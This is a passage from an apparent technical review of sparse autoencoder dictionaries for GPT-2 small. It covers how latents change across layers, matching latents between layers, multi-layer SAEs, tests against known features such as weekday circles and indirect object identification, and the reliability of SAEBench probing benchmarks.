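| OpenAI's layer 10 | the file-path latent discussed under dashboards | promotes a backslash and "AppData" |

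*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) describes the first two. Both have related latents that are more specialised or less specialised. A latent at layer 4 responds to "evidence" mainly in court cases, and one at layer 5 responds to "special" in several contexts.

Automatic labels are a poor way to find such examples. Neuronpedia has two labels for latent 22413 at Bloom's layer 11, one about expressing uncertainty and the other about repeated characters or symbols, so at least one must be wrong or incomplete.

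In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted the latents in Bloom's suite that respond to one word. To qualify, a latent needed at least 60% of its 20 strongest activations to be on the same word, the second strongest had to be at least 30% weaker than the strongest, and the word had to be complete. Only 364 latents passed, and 91% of them were in layer 0. The paper gives the share as 1.48%, but that divides by the number of latents in one layer. The share of all 294,912 latents is 0.12%.

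The total is probably much too low. If the 20 activations must come from separate places in the text, as the first condition seems to require, a latent that responds equally to every "panic" fails the second condition. Even in layer 0, where latents can detect only tokens and positions, just 1.35% passed. Loosening the thresholds and allowing word fragments raised the count to 7,171. The concentration in layer 0 is therefore more informative than the total.

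### OpenAI's layer sweep

Gao and colleagues compared dictionaries across the layers of GPT-2 small, all with 32,768 latents and k = 32. Unlike in Bloom's suite, the number of active latents therefore stays the same at every depth. The paper plots the results without listing the values:

| Measure | Where the latents do better |
| --- | --- |
| Explanations made of short token patterns (N2G) | early layers |
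| Predicting known properties of a text from a single latent | later layers |
| Affecting few of the model's output scores | later layers |

For the last measure, Gao and colleagues remove one latent at one token and record how every logit changes over 16 positions, starting no earlier than that token. They subtract the median change at each position and put all the changes into one long vector, δ. The measure is

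affected share = (‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂)² / (number of logits)

If m logits change by the same amount and the rest stay the same, the squared ratio is m. By this measure, latents at layer 8 affect 10% to 14% of the logits, compared with about 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream. The latents' effects are sparse only relative to those of single coordinates, since 10% of the logits at 16 positions is about 80,000, or 5,000 tokens per position.

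Part of the trend towards sparser effects is unavoidable. After the last block, no attention layers remain to carry a change to later tokens, so removing a latent at one position can affect only that position. If the measure covers 16 positions, it cannot exceed 1/16, or about 6%, however broad the latent's effect is at that position. A late latent can therefore score as sparser than one at layer 8 without having a more specific meaning.

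The results on explanations are also less certain evidence of a real change, because a latent for legal writing could have a clear meaning and still score badly with N2G. The results on text properties are better evidence, because many of these properties depend on several words and because the width and k do not vary. But early layers need more training tokens to converge, so differences in training could still contribute to the results.

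### Two groups of latents at layer 8

The change from words to contexts is incomplete at layer 8. Gao and colleagues found that the latents there form two loosely separated groups. They had asked whether the model keeps different kinds of features in different subspaces of the residual stream, and looked for this in the encoder directions:

1. Stack all the encoder directions into a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition, which gives a new set of axes for the stream.
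2. Record how strongly each latent depends on each axis.
3. Sort the latents so that those with similar patterns are next to each other.

About 25% of latents mostly use about 25% of the dimensions (roughly 192 of 768), and the other latents mostly use the rest. The sorted table therefore has two blurred blocks, rather than the two clean ones it would have if the two sets of latents read from completely separate subspaces.

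The smaller group's latents tend to respond to few vocabulary items. To measure this, Gao and colleagues take a latent's average squared activation on each vocabulary token v and divide by the total, which gives shares p_v that add up to 1. The effective number of tokens is then

m = exp(−Σ p_v ln p_v)

The published formula leaves out the minus sign. A latent that is equally active on four tokens has m = 4. If one token has a share of 97% and three others have 1% each, m is about 1.2, so weak stray activations add little to m. In the smaller group, m is always below 100, while in the larger one it can reach about 1,000.

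The smaller group also has longer encoder directions, which may have helped the decomposition separate the groups. The boundary is not strict, because latents in the larger group only sometimes respond to many tokens. Still, about a quarter of the dictionary's latents respond to a limited vocabulary even this late in the model. This is compatible with the count by Cho and colleagues, who found only about 33 single-word latents outside layer 0, because a latent that responds to 50 related words belongs to the smaller group but does not count as a single-word latent.

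### Which tokens a latent promotes

A dashboard lists only the ten tokens that a latent promotes most. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, used the scores for the whole vocabulary. For each latent in Bloom's layer 8 dictionary, they multiplied the decoder direction by GPT-2's output matrix, as the dashboards do, and summarised the shape of the resulting distribution. If s is a token's score, μ the average score and σ the standard deviation, two of the statistics are

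skewness = average of ((s − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((s − μ) / σ)⁴

A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Skewness is positive when a few tokens score far above the rest and negative when a few score far below. Kurtosis is high when there are extreme scores in either direction. Suppose a latent raises some tokens by the same amount and leaves the others at zero:

| Tokens raised, out of 50,257 | Skewness | Kurtosis |
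| --- | --- | --- |
| half of them | 0 | 1 |
| 1,873 (the size of Bloom and Lin's set of "-ing" verbs) | 4.9 | 25 |
| 10 | 71 | 5,024 |

Real latents give less extreme values because the other tokens' scores vary too. Bloom and Lin used these statistics to describe four kinds of latent:

- Local context latents have very high kurtosis. The clearest examples promote closing brackets or quotation marks.
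- Prediction latents have high positive skewness and promote a class of tokens, such as numbers or one form of a verb.
- Suppression latents have negative skewness and lower the scores of a set of tokens.
- Partition latents have widely spread scores and low kurtosis. They split the vocabulary into two large parts, for example by whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter.

The boundaries between these kinds are rough, and Bloom and Lin were unsure whether suppression and partition latents are distinct. They did not count the latents of each kind.

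Token set enrichment analysis tests which class of tokens a latent promotes. It adapts a method from genetics that checks whether a known set of genes is unusually active. The test ranks the vocabulary by the latent's scores, then goes down the list keeping a running total, which rises for each token in a chosen set and falls for each token outside it. A high peak near the top of the list means that the latent promotes the set. For example, with a set of three tokens, a vocabulary of six and steps of 1/3, the total would peak at 1 if the set's tokens ranked first, second and third, but at 1/3 if they ranked first, third and fifth.

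Bloom and Lin ran this test on the 5,000 latents with the highest skewness. Among the verb sets, the highest score was latent 5382's, for verbs ending in "-ing". It promoted all but a few tokens in that set, and the exceptions included "Viking" and "String", which the automatic tagger had mislabeled as verbs. Ten tokens can be too few to show what a latent promotes. Latent 89's dashboard suggested that it promotes pairs of capital letters, but the test linked it to tokens in capitals generally, a set of 2,775.

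A high score does not establish what a latent means. Latent 2896 scored well for boys' names, but it also promotes titles such as "Mr" and seems to be active often on punctuation after "he" or "his". The test can only find sets that someone thought to include.

Skewness and kurtosis can't easily show that late latents are more involved in prediction, for two reasons. First, Bloom and Lin plotted these statistics for every layer but analysed only layer 8 in detail. Second, as on the dashboards, a latent that only detects the current word can look as if it predicts that word. Cho and colleagues found single-word latents almost entirely in layer 0. For 89% of them, the most promoted token was the detected word itself, compared with 12% for other latents. High kurtosis in an early layer may therefore reflect detection.

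The same problem affects latent 18206 at layer 8, which promotes girls' names. GPT-2 splits "Carole" into "Car" and "ole", and the latent is active on that "ole" but not on "ole" alone. Its activity therefore depends on context, but it could be detecting the name being spelled or predicting another name.

Cho and colleagues tested the effects of single-token latents more directly by removing them in several models. They found that removing early latents mainly disrupted later layers, while removing late ones changed the output directly. Their figures for this difference come from Gemma 2, so its size in GPT-2 small is uncertain.

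### Following a latent from layer to layer

Balcells and colleagues ran Bloom's SAEs on 10 million tokens and compared the activations of every pair of latents in adjacent layers. They counted a latent as passed through if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some latent in the next layer. By this standard, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to about 80% in the later layers.

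Some latents persist across several layers. One chain of latents for the word "panic" runs from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between each latent and its successor. Their Neuronpedia labels change much more than their activations do. The layer 2 label describes instances of the word "panic", while the layer 4 label describes a sense of urgency or crisis. Someone who read only the labels could conclude that GPT-2 had turned the word into a concept between those layers.

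Other latents look like combinations of earlier ones. Balcells and colleagues used two measures to find these:

necessity = share of the later latent's activations on which the earlier one is also active

sufficiency = share of the earlier latent's activations on which the later one is also active

Two layer 1 latents each have a necessity of at least 0.999 for a layer 2 latent for Estonia. One is for Baltic countries and the other is for place names, especially Estonian ones. The relationship resembles a logical AND, though high necessity does not establish that the Estonia latent is active whenever both layer 1 latents are. Two layer 0 latents for names containing "Life" each have a sufficiency of at least 0.999 for a layer 1 latent for "Life", which resembles an OR.

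These are all correlations. When Balcells and colleagues set earlier latents to zero, the effects on later ones were only weakly related to the correlations. Two highly correlated latents may both depend on something else, and for rare latents the correlation can be based on fewer than ten shared activations.

Cho and colleagues compared decoder directions instead and found that 86.8% of layer 0 latents had no match in layer 1, meaning no latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. The share without a match was 16% between layers 1 and 2 and 30% to 40% at later steps. They also compared the 50 main directions of each dictionary with those of the next. On a scale where 1 means that the two sets span the same subspace, the score was 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and above 0.9 for most later pairs.

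The two methods can disagree because one tracks when a latent is active and the other tracks the direction it writes in the residual stream. The activations of the "panic" latents at layers 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.97, although most directions change completely between those layers. Block 0 probably rewrites information about each token in new directions.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) introduces SAE Match, which matches latents between two layers without running any text through the model. It pairs the latents to minimize the squared differences between their weights. It first adjusts the weights for each latent's activation threshold, because the same feature can have a different scale at each layer. The experiments use Gemma 2, so they do not measure how many latents persist in GPT-2 small.

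### One dictionary for every layer

Training a single SAE on all layers would make it unnecessary to match latents between layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained such SAEs on five Pythia models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-2 small. Each layer's vector is a separate training example, so the same latent can be active at any layer, with the same decoder direction.

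Lawson and colleagues found that most latents were active at several layers over 10 million tokens, but that on a single token, a latent was usually active at only one. They had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream keeps what earlier blocks have written.

They measured this with the variance of the layer number, weighted by activation. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 8 on the other half. Its variance is 9 over all its tokens but 0 for any one token. Across the models, a latent's variance over all its tokens averaged 54% to 88% of the total variance. The variance within a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the latent's variance over all its tokens.

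One explanation is that GPT-2 and the other models gradually move information into different directions. Lawson and colleagues tested this on three Pythia models by translating each layer's vectors with a tuned lens, a learned linear map into the final layer's coordinates. With this change, latents were active at somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern remained. Competition to be among the 32 latents active at each layer may also contribute.

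Ordinary SAEs also reconstruct the stream poorly even one or two layers away from where they were trained. In Pythia-70M, an SAE trained on the stream after the first block left 7% of the variance unexplained there, 38% one block later and 63% two blocks later. A later SAE needs different directions even for latents that respond to the same words.

The evidence for GPT-2 small is weaker than for some of the other models. Its multi-layer SAE had 49,152 latents and explained 91% of the variance, but it raised the loss by an average of 0.76 across layers. Bloom's worst single-layer SAE raised it by about 0.27, though it used more active latents and was evaluated on different text.

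### Real change or a training artefact?

Changing only the sparsity of a dictionary can change which latents it learns. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares dictionaries of the same width for a Gemini model that differ in k. With 512 latents, 76% of those learned at k = 32 had a match at k = 128, using a cosine threshold of 0.7. With 32,768 latents, only 50% of those learned at k = 64 had one.

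In Bloom's suite, L0 is almost six times as high at layer 9 as at layer 0, so differences between the latents at those two layers could come from the large change in sparsity as well as from changes in the model. Adjacent layers are safer to compare because L0 never changes by more than 37% from one to the next. *Mechanistic Permutability* reports that smoothing out jumps in L0 between layers improved its matching of latents, so the drop in L0 from 71 to 54 between layers 9 and 10 could still leave some latents without a match.

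Every dictionary has 24,576 latents, so if later layers represent more features, their dictionaries can describe each one in less detail. Two specific latents might then merge into a broader one, and both would seem to disappear even if GPT-2 still represented the distinction between them. The early dictionaries have many dead latents and therefore unused capacity.

Balcells and colleagues tested whether the next dictionary was missing the latents that disappeared. If it was, the missing features should appear in its reconstruction error, but the researchers found no sign of them when they projected that error onto the earlier latents' decoder directions. This suggests that the features were gone, perhaps because they had split or merged. But the test would miss a feature whose direction had changed, because it covers only the old direction.

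None of these studies subtracts the disagreement between dictionaries trained separately on the same layer. Bloom's published SAEs allow a rough version of that control, because the feature-splitting series includes a second layer 8 dictionary with the same width as the main one, though a lower L0. If the two layer 8 dictionaries matched each other no better than the main one matches the layer 7 dictionary, most of the apparent change between layers 7 and 8 could come from differences in training.

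### How many entries are repeats?

No one has published a count of the latents in Bloom's suite that repeat one from an earlier layer, but the two matching studies allow a rough estimate. Layers 1 to 11 contain 270,336 of the suite's 294,912 latents. If 20% to 50% of these have a near-identical predecessor, as the figures from Balcells and colleagues suggest, then about 54,000 to 135,000 latents are repeats, or 18% to 46% of the suite.

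The figures from Cho and colleagues give about 157,000 to 179,000, or 53% to 61%. This estimate is looser because two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3 share only 9% of their squared length, and several latents can have the same successor. Both estimates compare only adjacent layers, so they miss latents that disappear and return in a later layer.

Balcells and colleagues describe passed-through latents as taking up dictionary entries without adding new information. This is true if the goal is to list distinct features, and 294,912 is far too high a count of those. In a layer-by-layer inventory, the repeats would show how long a feature remains in the stream, but Bloom's dictionaries do not link them. For example, latent 21891 at layer 0 and latent 19235 at layer 1 both detect "panic", and finding the connection requires comparing their activations or contexts.

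## Whether the dictionaries contain features the model is known to use

Finding gaps in a dictionary requires knowing which features it should contain. For GPT-2 small, an exact list is possible only at Bloom's layer 0, where it would consist of the 50,257 tokens and the 128 positions used in training. At later layers, researchers have to choose which features to look for. If they don't find one, the dictionary may have missed it or GPT-2 small may not have it.

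### What the layer 0 dictionary learned

There are only about 6.4 million possible inputs at layer 0 within the training length, so the researchers behind *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* could compute every latent's activation on all of them. They expected each activation to have the form

activation = g(token) + h(position)

with either g or h equal to zero, so that a latent detects tokens or positions but not both. To find the position latents, they averaged each latent's activation over all tokens at each position and took the highest of these averages.

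Only about 50 latents scored high, and almost none responded to both tokens and positions. The dictionary has therefore correctly separated token information from position information, although the training loss does not directly reward this. But it does not have a separate latent for every token or every position. The first few positions have their own latents, sometimes several each, while later positions share latents that cover a range. Neighbouring positions have very similar vectors, so giving each its own latent would improve the reconstruction little. The exact value of a later position might still be recoverable from the strengths of overlapping latents, but not from any single latent.

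There are about 19,600 other living latents, or one for every 2.6 tokens in the vocabulary, so not every token can have its own. This is a failure only if the model's features are individual tokens rather than properties that tokens share. The study looked only briefly at the token latents and did not count how many tokens have their own latent.

Some latents also activate on the wrong tokens at positions beyond the training length. One latent that should detect arrows such as "->" also activates on "leep" late in a passage.

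### Sixty-one guesses about later layers

Gao and colleagues compiled 61 yes-or-no questions about texts and checked whether any single latent could answer each one.

| What the question is about | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Two-word phrases, such as "credit card" or "magnetic field" | 21 |
| The language of a text | 9 |
| Science, common sense and reading comprehension | 9 |
| Facts about people, such as their occupation | 8 |
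| The topic of a news story | 4 |
| Moral judgements | 4 |
| Others, such as toxic comments, grammar and text written by GPT-2 | 6 |

For each question, they fitted a logistic regression to every latent separately and kept the best result:

probe loss = min over i, w and b of E[−y log σ(wzᵢ + b) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(wzᵢ + b))]

Here y is the correct answer (1 or 0), zᵢ is the score of latent i, w and b are fitted constants, and σ turns any number into a probability. If half the answers are yes, predicting a probability of 0.5 every time gives a loss of 0.69, and a latent that always separates the yes cases from the no cases gives a loss near 0. The reported figure is the average over all 61 questions.

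At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally did better. Raising k helped at first and then hurt, with poor results at k = 512. Top-k SAEs generally beat ReLU ones, and both did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream. The dictionaries thus contain directions for many properties that people would think to ask about, although training did not target those properties.

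The scores don't reliably measure how complete a dictionary is. Gao and colleagues call the metric noisy and note that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A third of the questions concern specific phrases, and GPT-2 small may have no feature for some of the others, such as those about science or ethics. Wider dictionaries could also do better partly by chance, because the best latent is picked from as many as 131,072 candidates rather than 2,048. Finally, zᵢ is a latent's value before the top-k selection, so a latent can do well on the test even if it rarely ranks high enough to be active.

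### Latents that do something

A latent can detect a property that GPT-2 never uses, so Gao and colleagues also removed latents one at a time (results in the previous section). Single coordinates scored about 60%, close to the 64% (2/π) expected for a vector of random changes drawn from a bell curve. They are therefore hardly more selective than random changes, while latents, at 10% to 14%, are clearly more selective.

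Gao and colleagues also found that the effects often made sense. The latent for nested quotation marks promotes tokens that close both sets at once, and the latent for broken patterns promotes both further breaks and a return to the pattern.

Below k = 512, effects became more selective as k increased, but token-pattern explanations got worse, so no value of k is best by every test. Selective effects also don't show that GPT-2 uses a latent as one unit, because a composite latent for "blue square" could have very selective effects even if the model stored blue and square separately.

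The opposite problem is that a dictionary may omit features that matter. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, argue that SAEs neglect features with small activations, even if these strongly influence the output, because missing them adds little squared error. They found that the effect of a change to GPT-2's activations can vary by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on its direction. Their "g-SAE" therefore chooses the k latents with the highest value of

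z × (1 + β|g · d|)

where z is the latent's score, d is its decoder direction, g is the gradient of the model's loss and β is a constant. Suppose that β is 10, one latent has a score of 3 and no estimated effect on the loss, and another has a score of 1 and |g · d| = 0.5. With k = 1, an ordinary top-k SAE keeps the first. The g-SAE keeps the second, whose value is 6.

A g-SAE uses gradients to select latents. At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, adding a g-SAE latent's direction to the residual stream raised the probability of its associated tokens, on average, over five times as much as doing the same with a latent from an ordinary top-k SAE. The strongest latents in each SAE had similar effects, but the g-SAE had fewer latents with almost no effect. This suggests that a fair number of latents in an ordinary dictionary have little effect on the predictions they seem to promote. However, these SAEs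 were trained on only about 14 million tokens, and at k = 32 about 43% of the top-k latents and 34% of the g-SAE latents were dead. The gradient also depends on the next token, so the g-SAE selects latents using information that GPT-2 doesn't have at that point.

### Naming the indirect object

A stricter test is to choose a task for which researchers already know what information GPT-2 small uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses indirect object identification, the task mentioned earlier in which the model has to supply "Mary" rather than "John". Earlier work found that some attention heads detect the repeated name and its position, others use this information to steer attention away from that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

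The information involved comes down to three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of them appears first. Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from these directly. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is

u(Mary) = average activation when the indirect object is Mary − average activation over all sentences

and likewise for every other name and for the order. The reconstruction of any activation is the overall average plus three of these vectors. To change Mary to Alice, one subtracts u(Mary) and adds u(Alice). This supervised dictionary preserved GPT-2's performance on the task, and its edits mostly changed only the attribute they were meant to. It therefore gave Makelov and colleagues a realistic standard for SAEs.

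The SAEs did not have to use the same three directions. For each edit, a search could replace one active latent with one from the target sentence, the same number of changes as in the supervised edit. An edit succeeded if GPT-2 then predicted the same token as it did with the target sentence's real activation. The researchers also measured how much of the original activation an edit removed, because an SAE with one latent for each combination of names and order would otherwise get a perfect score by replacing everything at once.

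| SAE | Trained on | Preserves the task | Edits one attribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | sentences from the task | well | much worse than the supervised dictionary |
| Gated or top-k | sentences from the task | no comparison in the main results | about as well as the supervised dictionary, especially top-k |
| ReLU | OpenWebText | poorly | worst |

The task-trained and OpenWebText SAEs both had many latents that closely matched an attribute or a combination of attributes. So an SAE can contain recognisable latents for a task and still give poor control over it.

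The last row is the most relevant to Bloom's suite, which has the same kind of encoder and training text. But Makelov and colleagues worked with the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, not the residual stream. The best results come from SAEs trained on only one kind of sentence, so they don't show that OpenAI's general-purpose top-k dictionaries would do as well. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) is more encouraging about general use. It applies SAEs to the outputs of whole attention layers to inspect every head in GPT-2 small and to study what information the same circuit carries.

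### Weekdays in a circle

All these tests look for one direction per property. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether some features need more than one. A feature that looks two-dimensional could be just separate features combined, so Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could fail the first condition by varying independently, and dog breeds could fail the second if each had its own direction. The seven days of the week arranged in a circle are a good candidate for an irreducible feature, because no direction in the plane responds to one day and is zero for the other six.

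They searched Bloom's dictionaries as follows:

1. Group latents whose decoder directions are similar.
2. For each group, reconstruct activations using only the latents in that group.
3. Find the directions in which these reconstructions vary most, and look for shapes that cannot be split.

At layer 7, the groups for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in calendar order. On an automatic score for irreducibility, they ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups. The circle usually appears in the second and third directions of variation. The first measures how strongly the whole group is active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

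The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE spreads a circle over many latents. Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at about 51. Since activations cannot be negative, covering the plane with two axes takes four latents, one for each end of each axis. Tuesday then needs two active latents, at 0.62 and 0.78, for a total of about 1.4. If each day has its own latent, Tuesday needs only one, with an activation of 1. The seven-latent dictionary is sparser, but its entries don't show that the days form a circle. Similarly, about 50 position latents at layer 0 together trace a single curve.

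Does GPT-2 use the circle? Engels and colleagues tested the obvious application, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday questions right, of 49 | Month questions right, of 144 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

GPT-2 small does no better than guessing on these calculations, so there is no successful calculation to explain. The causal evidence comes from the other two models. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average, the answer changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole layer's activation at that token. At layer 8 of Mistral, the circle found with an SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the prompts. It also worked two layers earlier, where the directly fitted circle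 failed. GPT-2 small may use its circles for something else, such as continuing a list of days, but these experiments do not test that.

It is also unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret and did not know why. The features may be rare, most may have more than two dimensions, or the grouping method may miss them.

### Latents that belong together

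The weekday latents resemble one another but rarely need to be active together. Other latents do occur together. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom had suggested looking for both kinds, reasoning that the L1 penalty discourages latents from being active together unless doing so helps the reconstruction. Clarke reports in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* that groups of latents that are active together map out interpretable subspaces, where the latents combine their meanings or help to resolve an ambiguity. A comment on the post *Broken Latents* describes a group at layer 8, in the 24,576-latent dictionary of the feature-splitting series, that seems to encode how far into a web address a token is. Most latents in these groups still make sense individually.

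A list with one entry per feature represents these cases badly. It counts the weekday circle as seven or more features, and the entry for Tuesday can be correct without recording that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. Joining similar latents into one "weekday" entry would fix the count but lose the order. The list would have to record the group and the arrangement of its members, which dashboards do not show. Wider dictionaries don't solve this, since they can add points around the circle without describing the circle itself.

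The one-latent probe also gives misleadingly low scores for features spread across several latents. Suppose half of a set of texts mention a day of the week, with every day equally common, and the dictionary has a perfect latent for each day. The best single latent activates on only a seventh of the texts that mention a day, so its accuracy is 57%, compared with 50% for chance. This score would make the dictionary appear to lack a feature for days of the week, even though the seven latents together detect them perfectly.

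### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Newer benchmarks let a probe combine several latents. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the tests in SAEBench and included a GPT-2 small dictionary of about 32,000 latents for the stream after block 6, apparently OpenAI's. The table gives its accuracy on two collections of classification tasks:

| Latents the probe can use | SAEBench's original 5 datasets | The newer 113 datasets |
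| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 82.2% | 72.4% |

On the original datasets, using five latents instead of one raises accuracy by 12 points, which suggests that the dictionary spreads many of those categories over several latents. On the larger collection, the gain is only 3 points. The low accuracy there could mean that the dictionary lacks latents for the properties or that GPT-2 small does not represent them. A probe on the full residual stream would help distinguish these explanations. Chanin cites earlier work in which plain logistic regression did better than probes on SAE latents, even with little data or noisy labels.

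The accuracies are also less impressive when compared with a random baseline. An SAE on Gemma 2 2B scored 85.8% on a reduced version of the five-latent test, but an SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 74.4%. Chanin does not give this baseline for GPT-2 small. Shuffling the trained SAE's decoder directions barely changed its score (85.7%), because the probe uses only the activations. A dictionary can therefore pass even if every latent writes the wrong direction. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) similarly warns that correlational measures of concept separation do not establish that the concepts can be steered independently.

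Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features. SAEs whose directions matched the true ones more closely generally got higher probing scores, which supports the method. But a rather inaccurate dictionary can also score well. With 16 latents per probe, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between its directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79.

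Two other SAEBench tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did badly, and Chanin recommends using neither. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on texts where, for example, profession and gender always go together, then measures how far removing the gender latents corrects the probe. A dictionary made of the true features scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 SAEs trained on the artificial data. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the latents for one category leaves the probes for other categories unharmed. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer.

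The checks against known features and over the course of training used artificial data and Gemma 2 2B, so they apply to GPT-2 small only indirectly. Chanin did measure random noise on the GPT-2 small dictionary by running each test five times with different seeds. Chanin's formula multiplies the standard deviation by 3.93 to get the smallest meaningful difference between two dictionaries. For the 113-dataset probes, the standard deviation was about 0.001, so a difference of about 0.004 would be meaningful. For spurious correlation removal with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.060, so the difference would have to be about 0.24, which is more than the dictionary's average score of 0.22 on that test.
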